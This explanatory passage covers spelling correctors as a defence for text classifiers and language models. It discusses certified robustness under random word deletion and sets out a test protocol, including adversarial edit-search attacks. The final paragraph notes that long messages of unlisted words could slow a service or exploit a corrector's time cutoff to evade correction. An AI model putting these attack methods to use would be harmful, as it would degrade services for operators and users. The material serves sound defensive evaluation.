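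Guarantees based on random deletion work with transformers. The method in *AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, so that the number left stays roughly constant. *AdaptDel* emphasises that this multiplied the median number of variants covered by the guarantee by up to 10³⁰. Each extra word edit multiplies the number of variants by roughly ten million, so a gain of 10³⁰ amounts to only about four more edited words.

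The gain was much smaller on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, where the task was to predict one of five ratings. The guarantee covered an average of 0.99 edited words per review, compared with 0.75 for the earlier method with a fixed deletion rate. Accuracy on unedited reviews was 57.0%, compared with 69.3% for the same model without a guarantee.

A word-by-word corrector can run in front of such a classifier without weakening the guarantee, because changing one input word changes at most one corrected word. A corrector that uses context may change several words after one edit, so the guarantee no longer applies to the text as typed. A guarantee over character edits doesn't carry over with either corrector, since a one-letter edit can make the corrector choose a completely different word.

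### A test protocol

An operator can test a corrector with five measurements. All of them should use the complete system, with the same character clean-up, word list and settings as in live use. The test texts should be separate from those used to choose these settings.

The evaluation starts with accuracy on clean texts. The evaluator runs the same unaltered texts with and without the corrector and counts how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If 50 of 2,000 answers become wrong and 20 become right, accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.4 (√70 / 2,000), so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is bad if this loss is larger than the accuracy the corrector can recover on the misspelled texts the system is expected to receive.

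The next step is to measure how often the corrector changes rare words that are already spelled correctly. The test uses real sentences containing names, technical terms and dialect words that the reference vocabulary lacks. If the corrector changes none of 300 such words, its true false-correction rate is probably below 1%. The result is bad if the rate fails the break-even condition for any language community or type of word.

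Measuring accuracy on natural errors requires misspellings from real users, with the intended text marked by someone who understands it. The errors must suit the writing system. In Korean, several letters combine into one block, and people type the letters one at a time, so one wrong key can turn 물 ("water") into 불 ("fire"). A test designed for English, which adds, deletes or swaps whole characters, would rarely produce that error. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily in four language models as such errors increased, and that larger models were no less vulnerable. If a model scores no higher on corrected text than on the uncorrected errors, the operator should leave the corrector out, unless it is there to stop attacks.

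To measure attack success, evaluators should let the search choose edits by their effect on the complete system. They should run it with all five limits, with each limit lifted in turn, and with none, and report the number of edits allowed, versions tried and the attack success rate. People should then read a sample of the successful attacks and remove those that changed the correct answer. This step can matter a great deal, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of word-replacement attacks changed the meaning. For a system that writes free text, the operator also needs a rule for deciding when an answer is wrong.

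One bad result is an attack success rate close to that of the same model without the corrector. Another is a low rate that rises sharply when one limit on the attack is removed, as it did for robust encodings. A rate near zero also needs checking, because the attack may be weak. The attack should succeed often against the undefended model, and allowing more edits should never make it less successful. On a few short texts, the operator can try every possible single edit and see whether the attack's search missed any that make the model fail.

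Finally, the delay should be measured on the live system's hardware and at its traffic levels. The test should record the slowest 1% of requests as well as the average, because the average can look fine while some requests take far too long. It should also include long messages in which every word is unlisted, because a corrector that searches for candidates only when it meets an unknown word will do the most work on these. A delay above the system's time limit on such messages is a bad result, since anyone could then slow the service down by sending them. If the corrector stops at a time limit and passes the rest of the text through unchanged, the attack test should be repeated with long messages, because an attacker could use that limit to avoid correction.
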